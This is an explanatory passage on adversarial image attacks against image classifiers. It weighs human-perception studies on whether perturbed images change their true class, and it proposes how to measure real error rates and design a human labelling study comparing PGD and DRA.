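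Elsayed and colleagues define the true class as the label of the clean source image. They argue that they fooled people without changing the class, because viewers without a time limit generally still see the original class. Their evidence is fairly informal. They invite readers to look at the pictures, and they surveyed 13 participants by email about one spider that people often mistook for a snake. They also show a cat, not used in the experiment, that already looked somewhat like a dog. A change of only 8 levels made it look more like a dog, even after a long look.

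A later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), reports that subtler perturbations made to fool networks also bias human choices. This bias does not mean that people would give the image a new label. They could pick an elephant altered toward "clock" as the more clock-like of two pictures slightly more often than chance and still have no doubt that it shows an elephant.

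*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports much stronger effects. Small perturbations computed on robust networks can strongly change the category that people see, and can steer it to a chosen one. A successful distribution-matching attack should produce this kind of change. The paper describes its estimates as lower bounds, because the networks only approximate human vision and may miss other effective perturbations. Perturbations from ordinary networks do not change what people see, but this does not show that DRA's would also fail to, because DRA's retrained surrogates also yield perturbations with recognisable features.

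If people see a cat in an altered photograph of a dog, it is debatable whether the photograph has changed class or has fooled them. The camera recorded a dog, and the source label is "dog". But if the true class is whatever people decide after careful consideration, no attack can fool a person who has time to look. Elsayed and colleagues accept this consequence and say that research on viewers without a time limit will need a better standard of truth than human labels.

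The answers people can choose from matter as much as the viewing time. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate the label a machine gives to images ranging from television static to photographs of objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found the agreement weak and traced much of it to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Five further experiments varied the images, the attack and the answers on offer, and agreement fell to near chance once these factors were controlled. Both papers concern whether people can match the machine's label, but the choice of answers can also distort a test of whether an image moved toward another class still looks like its original class. If "corn" is the only yellow option, people may choose it for a yellowish frog without seeing any corn.

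Recent studies leave the question open at the smaller budgets common in robustness tests. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined changes of up to 8/255 that fooled a classifier on CIFAR-100. It reports that these changes "not infrequently" affected human perception in a similar way, though benchmarks count all such cases as successful attacks. The paper gives no rate, so this observation shows a possible problem but not how common it is.

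In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images had been altered. Each person saw 50 images, consisting of ten pictures in five versions, one unaltered and four with changes limited to 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. A change that nobody can detect keeps the label, but people can also notice faint static on a frog and still call it a frog, so detection is a stricter test than label preservation.

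Using a robust network instead of people would make such checks easier. However, a robust network may not categorize images as people do, an objection stated in the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study with an online experiment. Using a robust network as the judge is also circular when the attack uses similar networks as surrogates.

### What a success rate counts

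A targeted success rate measures how often an attack makes the victim model predict the target class. Researchers have to compare those predictions with what people see in the altered images to learn how many are wrong.

| | People see the source class | People see the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Victim gives the source label | Correct | Invariance-based error |
| Victim gives the target label | Adversarial example | Correct |

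Images in which people see both classes, or neither, need a separate count. The standard success rate includes the whole bottom row. If S is the success rate and K is the share of successful images in which people still see the source class, the rate of real errors is S × K. With S = 90% and K = 70%, it is 63%.

K has to be measured on images that fooled the victim. If people instead judge a random sample of all altered images and 70% keep their class, then with a success rate of 90% the real error rate could be anywhere from 60% to 70%. The sample also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. ScoreAG's result of 47 out of 50 altered photographs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 98%.

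The viewers should have no time limit, and their options should include the source class, the target class, other classes with similar colours, "both" and "neither". Unaltered photographs show how often people agree on the label without an attack, and flipped perturbations show how much confusion comes from noise alone. The study should report how the answers to each image divide, because a majority vote would not show that 40% of people saw an image as corn. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them breeds that few people can name, so the options will have to be broader than the classifier's labels. Elsayed and colleagues used six broad classes for this reason, and Kollovieh and colleagues chose CIFAR-10.

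Running the same test on PGD and DRA at 16/255 would also give evidence about why DRA transfers. If people see frogs in nearly all of DRA's successful images, its high success rates reflect real errors, but the images have not reached the distribution of corn in any way people can see. If people see corn more often in DRA's images than in PGD's, the distribution-based explanation gains support, and some of the images counted as DRA's successes were classified correctly.
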